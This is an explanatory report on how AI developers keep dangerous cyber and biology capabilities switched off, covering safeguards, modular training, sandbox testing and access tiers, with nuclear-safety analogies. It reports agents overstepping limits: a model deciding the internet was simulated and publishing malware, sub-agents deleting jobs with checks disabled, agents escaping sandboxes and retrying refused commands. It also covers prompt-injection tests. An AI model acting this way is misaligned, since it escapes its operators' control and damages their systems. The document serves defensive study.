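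The amount of evidence required before acting makes a large difference to the risk of acting by mistake. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish launch on warning, which needs a signal from either satellites or radar, from launch under attack, which needs both. Requiring both rules out more false alarms but leaves leaders less time. Marsh's US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), concluded that accidental war was not very probable with launch under attack but "significantly more likely" with launch on warning.

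Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because people count false alarms differently. From 1977 to 1983, American officers held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible missile launches. Some researchers treated all of these as false alarms. Marsh objected that many were responses to real events, such as Soviet test launches, and counted only six false alarms from 1978 to 1980.

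Barrett and colleagues used the conference figures in a model of how such alarms might lead to war between the two countries. Their median estimate was a 0.9% chance of an accidental launch each year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. This range is too wide to show whether the risk is tolerable. A more useful result is that about half of the average risk came from crises, even though the model assumed that crises were rare and lasted no more than 30 days. A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis because an attack is more likely then, which gives leaders good reason to take the alarm more seriously.

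Critics want both countries to "de-alert" their missiles, for example by storing the warheads separately, so that nobody could launch within minutes. Ford attributes the best version of their argument to Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan, and it applies even without an official policy of launching on warning. Blair argues that a large attack would destroy much of the command system needed to organise retaliation, even if many of the weapons survived. Leaders who receive a warning would therefore be under great pressure to launch while they still could. Sagan adds that warning systems are so complex, and have so little slack, that some errors will eventually get past every check. If a launch is physically impossible until after the incoming warheads should have landed, leaders will learn that an alarm was false before they can act on it.

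Defenders of the current arrangement reply that de-alerting would move the danger to earlier in a serious crisis. Each side would fear that the other was secretly preparing its missiles, so both would race to get theirs ready first. The winner would have a brief chance to attack an opponent who couldn't respond. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany felt it had to strike before Russia finished mobilising. Inspections might not help, because seeing the other side start to re-alert could set off the race. The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy accepted this argument and kept nearly all land-based missiles on alert.

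Ford (2010) observes in *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* that critics and defenders both want to give leaders more time, but critics are concerned with the minutes after a warning and defenders with the days before one.

The threshold formula helps explain the rest of the disagreement. C_false is the harm from a nuclear war started by mistake. C_missed is only what a country loses by retaliating later or less fully, because launching early doesn't stop warheads already on their way. If its submarines and command system would survive, that loss is small and the threshold should be close to certainty. Blair argues that leaders may not believe the command system would survive. The defenders argue that *p* isn't fixed, because an enemy who knows that a country has to wait may be more willing to attack.

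The defenders' argument is strongest against taking every missile off alert, and much weaker against measures that give leaders more time without starting a race. Ford proposes making command systems able to survive an attack, which would reduce the pressure to launch early without removing the option. Barrett and colleagues modelled the effect of both countries keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Missiles would take longer to arrive, so more false alarms could be resolved in time. This cut the median yearly risk in the model from 0.9% to 0.3%.

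### Autonomous weapons and cyber defence

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The directive doesn't state a probability threshold or require a person to approve each target.

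The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems, including those that defend an occupied base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them and they don't target people. This fits the threshold formula, since C_missed is high and there is no time to ask. But a Patriot battery defending itself in 2003 would probably have qualified for the same exemption. A weapon's need to act quickly is not evidence that it can reliably tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, so the exempt systems need realistic testing at least as much as the others.

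Other parts of the directive limit what happens after activation. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. Operators also need clear procedures for switching it on and off. These requirements would suit an AI agent that has permission to act alone, because they limit what the permission covers and how long it lasts.

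The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so it offers no threshold for automated cyber defence. The formula suggests setting a separate threshold for each type of response. Disconnecting one's own server is fairly easy to reverse, so a program can reasonably do it on modest evidence. Striking back at the computer that seems to be the source of an attack requires much stronger evidence, because that computer may belong to another victim. When Hugging Face disclosed that its systems had been broken into, it still didn't know who was responsible, and a program that struck back automatically would have had to choose a target with even less information.

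## Building the off state and testing it

Developers can keep a capability off by reducing the model's willingness to use it, controlling the text that goes in and out, limiting the tools the model can reach, or limiting what it knows. The table lists these methods roughly from the weakest protection to the strongest.

| Method | How it keeps the capability off | What can defeat it by accident | Main cost |
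|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model declines to help | The model misjudges the situation | Refusals of legitimate work |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs block dangerous requests and answers | Somebody disables them or routes traffic around them | More blocked work, and some delay |
| Withheld tools and network access | The agent has no login or connection | A shared service or an inherited permission | Tasks that need the tool stop |
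| Unlearning | Extra training suppresses the knowledge | Later training brings it back | Damage to related knowledge |
| Separate models | Most users get a model without the ability | The service sends a request to the wrong model | Another model to train and run |
| Training that leaves the capability out | The model never learns it, or learns it only in a removable part | Mislabelled training text | Several training runs, or new engineering |

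Withholding tools is the hardest safeguard to rank. It doesn't stop a model from writing an exploit that a person then runs, but it may protect against an agent acting alone better than any other safeguard in the table.

### Teaching the model to refuse

A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests, which leaves the underlying ability intact. OpenAI tested this with cyber requests that other AI models had written to trick its GPT models into helping. Astra refused 91.5% of them (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). Half of the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so Astra had probably learned more than a list of known tricks.

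Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of deliberate attacks in a test with OpenAI's other safeguards switched off, so the figure is not an accident rate. OpenAI warns that such results don't represent ordinary traffic. Refusal also depends on the model understanding its situation, and in an accident there may be no dangerous request to refuse. Mythos 5 was working on a legitimate security exercise when it published its malicious software package. Anthropic found that the model had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but that it had then concluded the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026.

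A mistake about who the user is can also unlock the capability. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a working exploit, compared with 92% under Blue access, which OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. An error that put ordinary customers in the Blue group would give them nearly all of the ability at once.

Refusals cost almost nothing to run, but a model can score well on refusal tests by refusing too much. OpenAI suspects that this explains some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the GPT-6 family. Refusal tests should therefore include harmless requests too.

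### Checking requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to block it. OpenAI uses two layers for Astra. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model identifies the kind of risk in the answer and blocks the most dangerous kinds. Some classifiers also read the numerical activity inside Astra as it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until another check has finished.

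Classifiers can catch a danger that the model has misjudged. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. But because a classifier is a separate program, it can also be missing without anyone noticing.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's own report, reports that the filters that block dangerous biology were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for all the outside contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models during that time. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped recording what they would have flagged, so reviewers saw nothing unusual. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

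When a filter reports nothing, either nothing dangerous has happened or the filter is off. An operator can check which is true by regularly sending a harmless test request that the filter should always block, and raising an alarm if the request gets through or leaves no record.

Changing the interface can also remove a safeguard. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the company's interfaces for developers. In another, the Responses API, some requests include nothing that links them into one conversation, so the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the task. An engineer who rewrites a program to use such requests could lose the automatic pause without changing any safety setting.

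OpenAI's monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each step, and the company says a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For its own security tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs. Checking first is safer when nobody can undo the action, but the agent has to wait for each check.

Stronger safeguards tend to block more harmless work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's Sol and Astra models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted blocked, up from 66.2% for Sol, but 4.7% of harmless requests to Astra failed, up from 1% for Sol.

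### Taking away tools and network access

Withholding a login or a connection works regardless of what the agent believes about its situation. When this protection fails, it is usually because the agent got the permission from somewhere else.

A limit on an agent has to apply to every agent it starts. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because no monitoring covered the agents. The company found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

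The barriers around an agent are also software, and a capable model may find flaws in them. OpenAI gave its models 22 targets resembling components of its internal systems, such as programs that run code, read files or control outgoing traffic. Astra broke into 10 of them and Sol into one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components, because containers and virtual machines provide further layers around some of them. But the result suggests that one layer of software isn't enough to contain a model as good at finding flaws as Astra.

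Removing a tool stops any task that needs it, but better preparation can sometimes remove the need. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that stays offline and installs no software during a run, so agents don't need a package service like the one through which OpenAI's earlier agents escaped.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is further training that tries to suppress something a model already knows. One method, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible when it predicts dangerous text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that a little retraining on the dangerous subject reversed most of the effect, so MaxEnt had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. A company could accidentally restore such knowledge, for example by training the model further on the company's security reports.

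Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, point out that the dangerous and harmless parts of a field share vocabulary and concepts, so both unlearning and refusal training tend to suppress harmless expertise. Their alternative marks dangerous sentences with a special token, a symbol the model reads as one unit. The model learns to answer dangerous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent, as it is in use.

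Lee and colleagues found that refusals became more selective the more knowledge of the dangerous subject the model retained. Removing that knowledge may therefore make a model worse at telling dangerous work from harmless work. However, their method leaves the ability in the model, and a fault that added the token to a request would presumably unlock it.

### Never teaching it

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data and train a separate model for each group of users. Roland and colleagues call separately trained models the gold standard, because a model not trained on the material contains much less dangerous knowledge that could be recovered. But five versions require five training runs, which is too expensive for the largest models.

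Filtering also depends on sorting the data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes attempts to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter took out only the biology articles, which can leave biology behind in related articles. A stricter one also took out medicine, chemistry and environmental science, including a good deal that most users want. The researchers got a better balance by keeping all the articles and confining what the model learned about biology to a part of the model they could remove.

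Roland and colleagues developed this idea into gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that produces several versions of a model from one training run.

1. The developer labels the training text as either general or belonging to one hazardous domain, such as virology.
2. Each layer of the network has a large core block, and the developer adds a small module beside it for each domain.
3. When the model trains on general text, the core learns from it. Now and then a randomly chosen module runs too, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.
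4. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The other modules stay off and don't change.
5. When the developer runs the finished model, it keeps the core and the modules that the user may have, and removes the rest.

The output of each modified block is a simple sum:

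output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

where x is the input and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the text decides which module learns from it, so the model doesn't have to recognise virology for itself.

### What GRAM has shown so far

In their main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). The training text contained 16 billion tokens of general material and 160 million from four specialised domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

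Each model was scored by its *compute ratio* in each domain. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts text in that domain as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. A good off state has a low ratio for the removed domain and a ratio near 1 for everything else.

GRAM closely matched separately filtered models, both in the capabilities it kept and in those it removed. Small add-ons trained onto a finished general model did equally well one at a time. But unlike GRAM's modules, these add-ons generally got worse when several were on together.

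GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training text. Its ratio for removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treats any unlabelled virology as general text. The likely reason is that once labelled examples have made a module specialise, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module too. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports the same pattern. This matters for accidents because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. (Even 0.60 is far from zero, since a general knowledge of English helps a model predict text about anything.)

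To test whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers retrained each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. The researchers caution that with much more retraining, even a filtered model would recover some of the knowledge. A customer with a large private library of security reports could easily exceed half a million tokens.

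GRAM reduced training cost fivefold because one run produced five versions: the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules. Four modules can in principle be combined in 16 ways, so the saving could be larger.

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and larger models had less of the removed knowledge relative to an ordinary model. This is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the virology it was supposed to keep didn't fit the trend, which they attribute to their settings.

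Nobody has yet shown that GRAM works at the scale of a model like Astra. The later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant might also weaken the separation, and Roland and colleagues didn't test this. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether a model could carry out an attack or a laboratory procedure. They also accept that it may be impossible to separate capabilities that overlap heavily, as attack and defence do in cybersecurity.

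GRAM also makes a capability very easy to switch on. Raising a module's weight from 0 to 1 fully restores the capability without changing the core's performance. If the module is loaded on the server, one wrong weight can therefore switch the capability on by accident. A developer who wants the capability to be absent rather than just locked has to keep the module off the machines that serve ordinary users.

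### Tying modules to verified users

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, had already proposed using modules of this kind to control access. Refusals and filters rely on guesses about who a user is, based on what the user writes. Wybitul would instead check credentials verified outside the conversation, such as membership of a research institution.

In his design, every user talks to the same model. Suppose someone asks which features of a virus's surface are recognised by human antibodies. The model begins to answer, and a gate inside it switches on the virology module. A separate mechanism detects this, checks whether the user's credentials cover virology, and stops the answer if they don't.

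GRAM has no such gate because the developer chooses the modules before the conversation starts, which is simpler and leaves less to go wrong. Wybitul's gate has to recognise the subject, and a faulty one might interrupt a harmless question. The credential check also has to be fail-safe. A gate that wrongly stays shut does limited harm, though, because the model then answers without the module. This holds only if the dangerous knowledge is confined to the module.

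Wybitul offers no experiments and calls the approach theoretical. GRAM supports his assumption that training can confine knowledge to a module, at least in fairly small models, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to open the right gate.

### Borrowing three principles from nuclear weapons

Sandia's engineers developed the principles of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability for the physical parts of warheads. Applying these principles to software is an analogy, but it leads to some specific design choices.

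*Isolation* suggests putting the agent on a network with no route to anything it could harm. Anthropic now asks the organisations that test its unreleased models to allow only one outside connection by default, to the model itself, and to keep that connection's access keys outside the test environment. It has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

A typed approval fails the *incompatibility* requirement for an unlock signal because an agent's surroundings are full of text, much as the old bombers were full of 28-volt wiring. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, it succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A better signal is a cryptographic key that a separate server checks and the model never reads.

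Other rules from weapon design also apply well to software. Designers don't store the unlocking pattern in the weapon, and an operator shouldn't store the key on any machine that the agent can search. Designers give each stronglink a different pattern so that one fault can't open both, and each software barrier needs a separate key for the same reason. They also make test signals very different from real ones. Similarly, a key for the staging system should never work on the live one. Unlike a warhead's pattern, a software key has to be secret, because an agent may look for it.

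*Inoperability* means that a serious fault should leave the system switched off. An operator could give the agent a login that expires after ten minutes and only the monitor can renew. If the monitor crashes, the agent loses access within ten minutes, even if nobody notices the crash. Weapon designers similarly place weaklinks beside stronglinks so that the same fire reaches both. Here, any fault that stops the monitor also stops the login from being renewed.

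With this design, the setting that disabled Anthropic's biology filters would also have stopped the contractors' work, and someone would have complained on the first day. The drawback is that the agent is interrupted whenever the monitor fails. If the monitor is down 0.1% of the time, the agent loses about nine hours a year.

### Testing from the inside

An engineer should test an off state before anyone relies on it. The first test is to log in with the agent's account, on the agent's network, and try every forbidden action. Anthropic, whose incidents began with an unchecked connection, now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

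It also recommends using the model itself to look for holes in the sandbox. The model first studies the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet is disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The search should be long because an evaluation may run thousands of times, and each run gives the model another chance to find a gap.

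A connection that opens or a login that works is an obvious failure, but other failures are easy to miss. If the agent can look up the address of an outside website, some traffic is getting out even if the page won't load. A filter has also failed if it blocks the test request but leaves no record. The engineer should repeat all of these checks from a second agent started by the first, since the second agent may have different permissions.

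### Tempting the agent with ordinary work

The next test is whether the agent exceeds its limits when an ordinary task gives it a reason to. One OpenAI test begins just after an automatic reviewer has refused one of the agent's commands. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a mistake in how the testers had set up the reviewer. Astra did not try to get round the refusal or exploit the mistake.

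Another test gives an agent a browsing task but no internet connection, only a message board with posts that encourage it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol participated on the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. Astra participated in 27% and never followed the instructions.

An agent can fail this kind of test while appearing to succeed. It may use another team's login, finish the task quickly, and report that all went well, so the engineer has to review its actions as well as the result. Warning signs include retrying a refused command in slightly different words, searching for other logins, and replying to strangers.

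Engineers should also follow Anthropic's advice to write a prompt's limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the model may start treating everything else it sees as possibly fake. Anthropic also tells partners to confirm that their tasks are solvable, so an engineer should set an impossible task only on purpose and in a sealed copy. Although a few hundred clean runs can't prove that an accident is very rare, a single failure is enough to show how one could happen.

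### Breaking one barrier at a time

A system with several barriers can seem safe when only one of them is working. To test for this, the engineer disables each barrier in turn and checks whether the others still block a forbidden command. A script can send the command from the agent's account, so the engineer doesn't need to get the model to misbehave first.

If the command succeeds with one barrier disabled, that barrier was the only one stopping it. Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, the test environment's configuration. A harmless trial with the internet connection deliberately opened would have revealed this, because nothing else would have stopped the traffic.

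The online shop could use this method on a sealed copy of both systems to test its protection against accidental changes to the live customer database. The results here are invented.

| What the engineer breaks | What should still block the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network rule that separates staging from the live database | The staging password and the automatic reviewer | Blocked |
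| The staging password, by substituting the live one | The network rule and the automatic reviewer | Blocked |
| The automatic reviewer, by crashing it | The network rule and the staging password | Blocked |
| The settings file, by copying the one from the live system | The automatic reviewer | A customer record changes |

The last test fails because the settings file contains the password, the network rule and the list of databases that the reviewer protects. An engineer who only broke the barriers individually would have seen three passes, so the test has to include the shared causes marked in the inventory as well as the barriers.

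It also helps if somebody other than the builder runs the test. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, according to the commentary on the risk report. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### Switching it off again

The last test covers safing. The engineer arms the capability in a sealed copy, lets the agent start a task, then switches the capability off halfway through and watches what continues.

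The switch may change a setting without turning the capability off. The agent may carry on with a login it already holds, another agent it started may keep running, or a job it scheduled may run that night. It may also have saved a key in a file, as OpenAI's agents did in the package service, where later agents found it.

The engineer should also time how long the switch takes to cut off access. If logins last ten minutes, an agent may keep its access for that long after somebody presses the switch, which is enough time to delete a database. It is also worth testing what happens when the system restarts or an old backup is restored.

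The agent's ordinary work should continue after the capability is switched off. If it doesn't, staff will have a good reason to leave the capability on.

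## Deciding who may switch it on, and when to change the default

At the online shop, the agent may change live customer records only when the on-call engineer approves. The rule doesn't specify who approves a change that the on-call engineer wants, which records an approval covers, or when the approval ends.

### The terms of a switch-on

A complete rule states who can request the capability, who approves the request, which targets the approval covers, how long it lasts, and what switches the capability off again. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to decide the same things for their vetted security customers. The shop's column is invented.

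| Term | Online shop | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The engineer who needs the change | Any employee can start an application, but an administrator must submit it | An organisation, or an individual for the lowest tier |
| Who approves | A second engineer | OpenAI, then an owner at the customer | Anthropic, together with the US government for the top tier |
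| Which targets | One named table in the live database | Systems the customer owns or has permission to test | The same, with power grids and similar systems only in the top tier |
| How long | 30 minutes | While the approval stands and the switch is on | While the approval stands |
| What returns it to off | Expiry, the end of the task, or an alarm | The user's switch, the owner's setting, or a lapsed requirement | Removal from the programme, or too many users |

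After OpenAI approves an organisation, access stays off by default until an owner enables it for chosen people or projects. In the coding tool Codex, the user must also turn on a switch before making a request.

OpenAI's API has been less strict. If a program didn't specify an access level, it got the highest level available to it. A developer who ran an old script in an enabled project could therefore turn on the capability by leaving out a setting. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, a program that leaves out the setting gets standard refusals. The new rule is safer because the default is no access, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

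Both companies allow customers to target only authorised systems, but this is only a condition of use, and an agent can break it accidentally by misreading an address. For its most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. This doesn't control which machines the agent attacks, so customers still have to enforce the limit on targets with their own network rules.

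Approved users can also lose access at a bad moment. Anthropic caps the number of users in some programmes, and an organisation that exceeds the cap loses access in every assigned workspace until it is back under the limit. A manager who adds one analyst too many during a break-in could cut off the whole team. An individual OpenAI customer who no longer has a qualifying hardware security key can lose approval, and replacing the key doesn't automatically restore that approval.

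OpenAI's own checks have failed too. After finding a fault in its identity verification, the company removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Removing access was safer because OpenAI couldn't rely on those checks, but it cut off some defenders who had done nothing wrong.

Changes to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so an owner who disables a project because an agent is misbehaving should also stop the agent.

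### OpenAI's tiers and Astra's staged release

Before August 2026, OpenAI had three levels of access. GPT-5.5 came with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was more permissive still. In August, the company reorganised the vetted levels into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By the end of November, the tiers worked like this:

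| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
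| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

The more capable the model, the higher the tier a customer needs before its restrictions loosen. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. The first to test it for advanced security work were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

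Three months later that had only partly happened. Blue users could get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval. The delay may be sensible, since Blue access unlocked nearly all of Astra's exploit-writing ability in OpenAI's tests. But "the right calibration" is not a measurable condition, so customers can't tell how close Astra is to meeting it, and OpenAI could delay indefinitely or give in to commercial pressure without breaking any commitment.

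### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing*, which gave a small group of selected organisations a preview of its Mythos model. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports nearly 50 initial partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare providers in more than 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

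Anthropic had said it would not release a model of this kind widely until it had very strong safeguards. In June it released Fable 5, which had those safeguards, to the public and kept Mythos 5 restricted. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes the release as the first public access to a model that Anthropic had previously kept to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company also put Mythos 5 into its security product, Claude Security, in August.

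The largest change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate programme that had given vetted security teams fewer restrictions on weaker models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The new programme has three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes in detail.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Expected review |
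|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | A few days |
| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on the organisation's own or clients' systems | Organisations only | A few weeks |
| Specialized | Also tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | A limited group of verified organisations | Case by case, with the US government |

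Organisations that qualify for Red Team get Defense access while they wait for the review. This is a good arrangement because the lower tier includes most of what a defender needs in an emergency.

Anthropic tested how much each tier unlocks by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage attack exercises, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Defense access leaves most of this attack capability off. An organisation that only needs to analyse malware has no reason to accept the extra accident risk of the Red Team tier.

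Since October, both companies have continued to widen access in some directions. On 30 November, Mythos 5.2 became available to verified US public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). OpenAI opened GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers earlier that month.

### Who should get the capability first

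The two companies have defended different approaches. When OpenAI opened its programme to vetted agencies at every level of American government, its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, said the company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools. She also said defence should not be reserved for "the Fortune 50" (Gold, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Small towns and hospitals are attacked too, and a programme limited to large companies leaves them to defend themselves without help.

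Anthropic argues that a slower release gives defenders a head start. In June, it predicted that cheap models with powerful cyber capabilities would soon be common, and said it wanted Glasswing to push institutions to prepare. If the organisations behind the most widely used software fix its flaws first, everyone who uses it benefits, including people without access to the model.

That argument depends on defenders using the time to fix flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. But when the project expanded in June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* reported that only 14% of the critical flaws found by then had been patched. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The low patching rate weakens the case for a long delay. It also weakens OpenAI's case, because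 a small town that can't fix the flaws it already knows about gains little from learning about more.

A small group isn't perfectly secure either. The Next Web reports that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos once.

Both companies argue mainly about deliberate attacks. The risk of an accident depends on how many organisations hold the capability and how well each one contains it, since many small risks can add up to a likely accident somewhere. Glasswing's restrictions kept the number of holders low. Small organisations probably have fewer people to check an agent's network rules, which is a reason to narrow their access but not to deny it.

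A 2025 policy proposal called *differential access* would combine the two approaches. Developers would consider how dangerous a capability is, how securely a given defender could handle it, and how much damage would follow if that defender were attacked. They would actively promote low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous ones by default to all but a few defenders. Even at the strictest level, the aim is to keep defenders ahead of attackers.

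The hard case is an organisation that is important but poorly prepared, such as a small water company. Giving it an exploit-writing agent could cause an accident, but denying it any help leaves the water supply exposed. Under one of the proposal's schemes, an expert organisation keeps the capability and runs the tests for others. The water company gets a list of flaws without having to contain the agent.

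Both companies now do something like this. Anthropic offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI uses computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Such services answer much of Baker's objection while giving few additional users access to the capability. But one tester works for many organisations, so a single misconfiguration could affect all of them, much as Irregular's tests caused trouble for several developers.

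In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI have moved closer together. Anthropic now accepts individual researchers, and OpenAI withholds its strongest models from most vetted defenders. They now differ mostly over which tier a given customer belongs in.

### Emergency access and how it decays

Any approval process will sometimes be too slow. Hospitals deal with this through *break-glass* access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A doctor who normally can't open a patient's record can override the restriction in an emergency by giving a reason, and the system logs the override for someone to review later.

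In 2006 Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large for anyone to check for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded in it were standard phrases or uninformative.

This kind of decay doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose a nurse moves to a new ward and the system doesn't give her access to its patients. She uses the emergency route, nothing bad happens, and she uses it again the next day. Because she can do her work, nobody corrects her normal permissions. Once hundreds of colleagues do the same, a real abuse looks like every other entry in the log. If staff use the override 1,000 times a week and each use takes five minutes to review properly, the reviews would take about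 83 hours a week, roughly full-time work for two people.

Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the log to improve the ordinary permissions, so that staff need fewer exceptions. An AI operator can do this by requiring that, if the same team uses emergency access for the same task three times in a month, somebody must either make that access part of the team's ordinary permissions or explain why the team shouldn't have it.

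AI incident responders also need an emergency route to switched-off capabilities, as Hugging Face's blocked analysis showed. It should open immediately, but only for people the operator approved in advance and only for the systems under attack. Using it should alert someone right away, because an unread log entry provides no protection. The route also has to work when a responder has lost every usual way of signing in. An individual OpenAI customer in that position must wait 48 hours after entering a recovery key, so a defender needs a spare hardware key before the incident starts.

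### When people approve everything

People can become less careful about approving requests even when every request goes through the normal route. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts. The agent shows these prompts before steps such as editing a file or running a command.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 95% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 95%. But a high approval rate does mean that users see long runs of harmless requests, which is when people stop reading them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 100 a day, the user will see a dangerous one about every ten days, after approving roughly 1,000 others.

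An operator can measure how much attention users pay to approval prompts by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks clearly wrong, such as one to delete a folder that doesn't exist. If users approve half of these test requests, the prompt prevents at most about half of the accidents of that kind, even if the approval log looks good.

Anthropic responded by having the agent ask for permission less often. It first added a sandbox that lets the agent work freely within set files and network addresses, which cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. It later added an automatic mode in which a classifier allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest.

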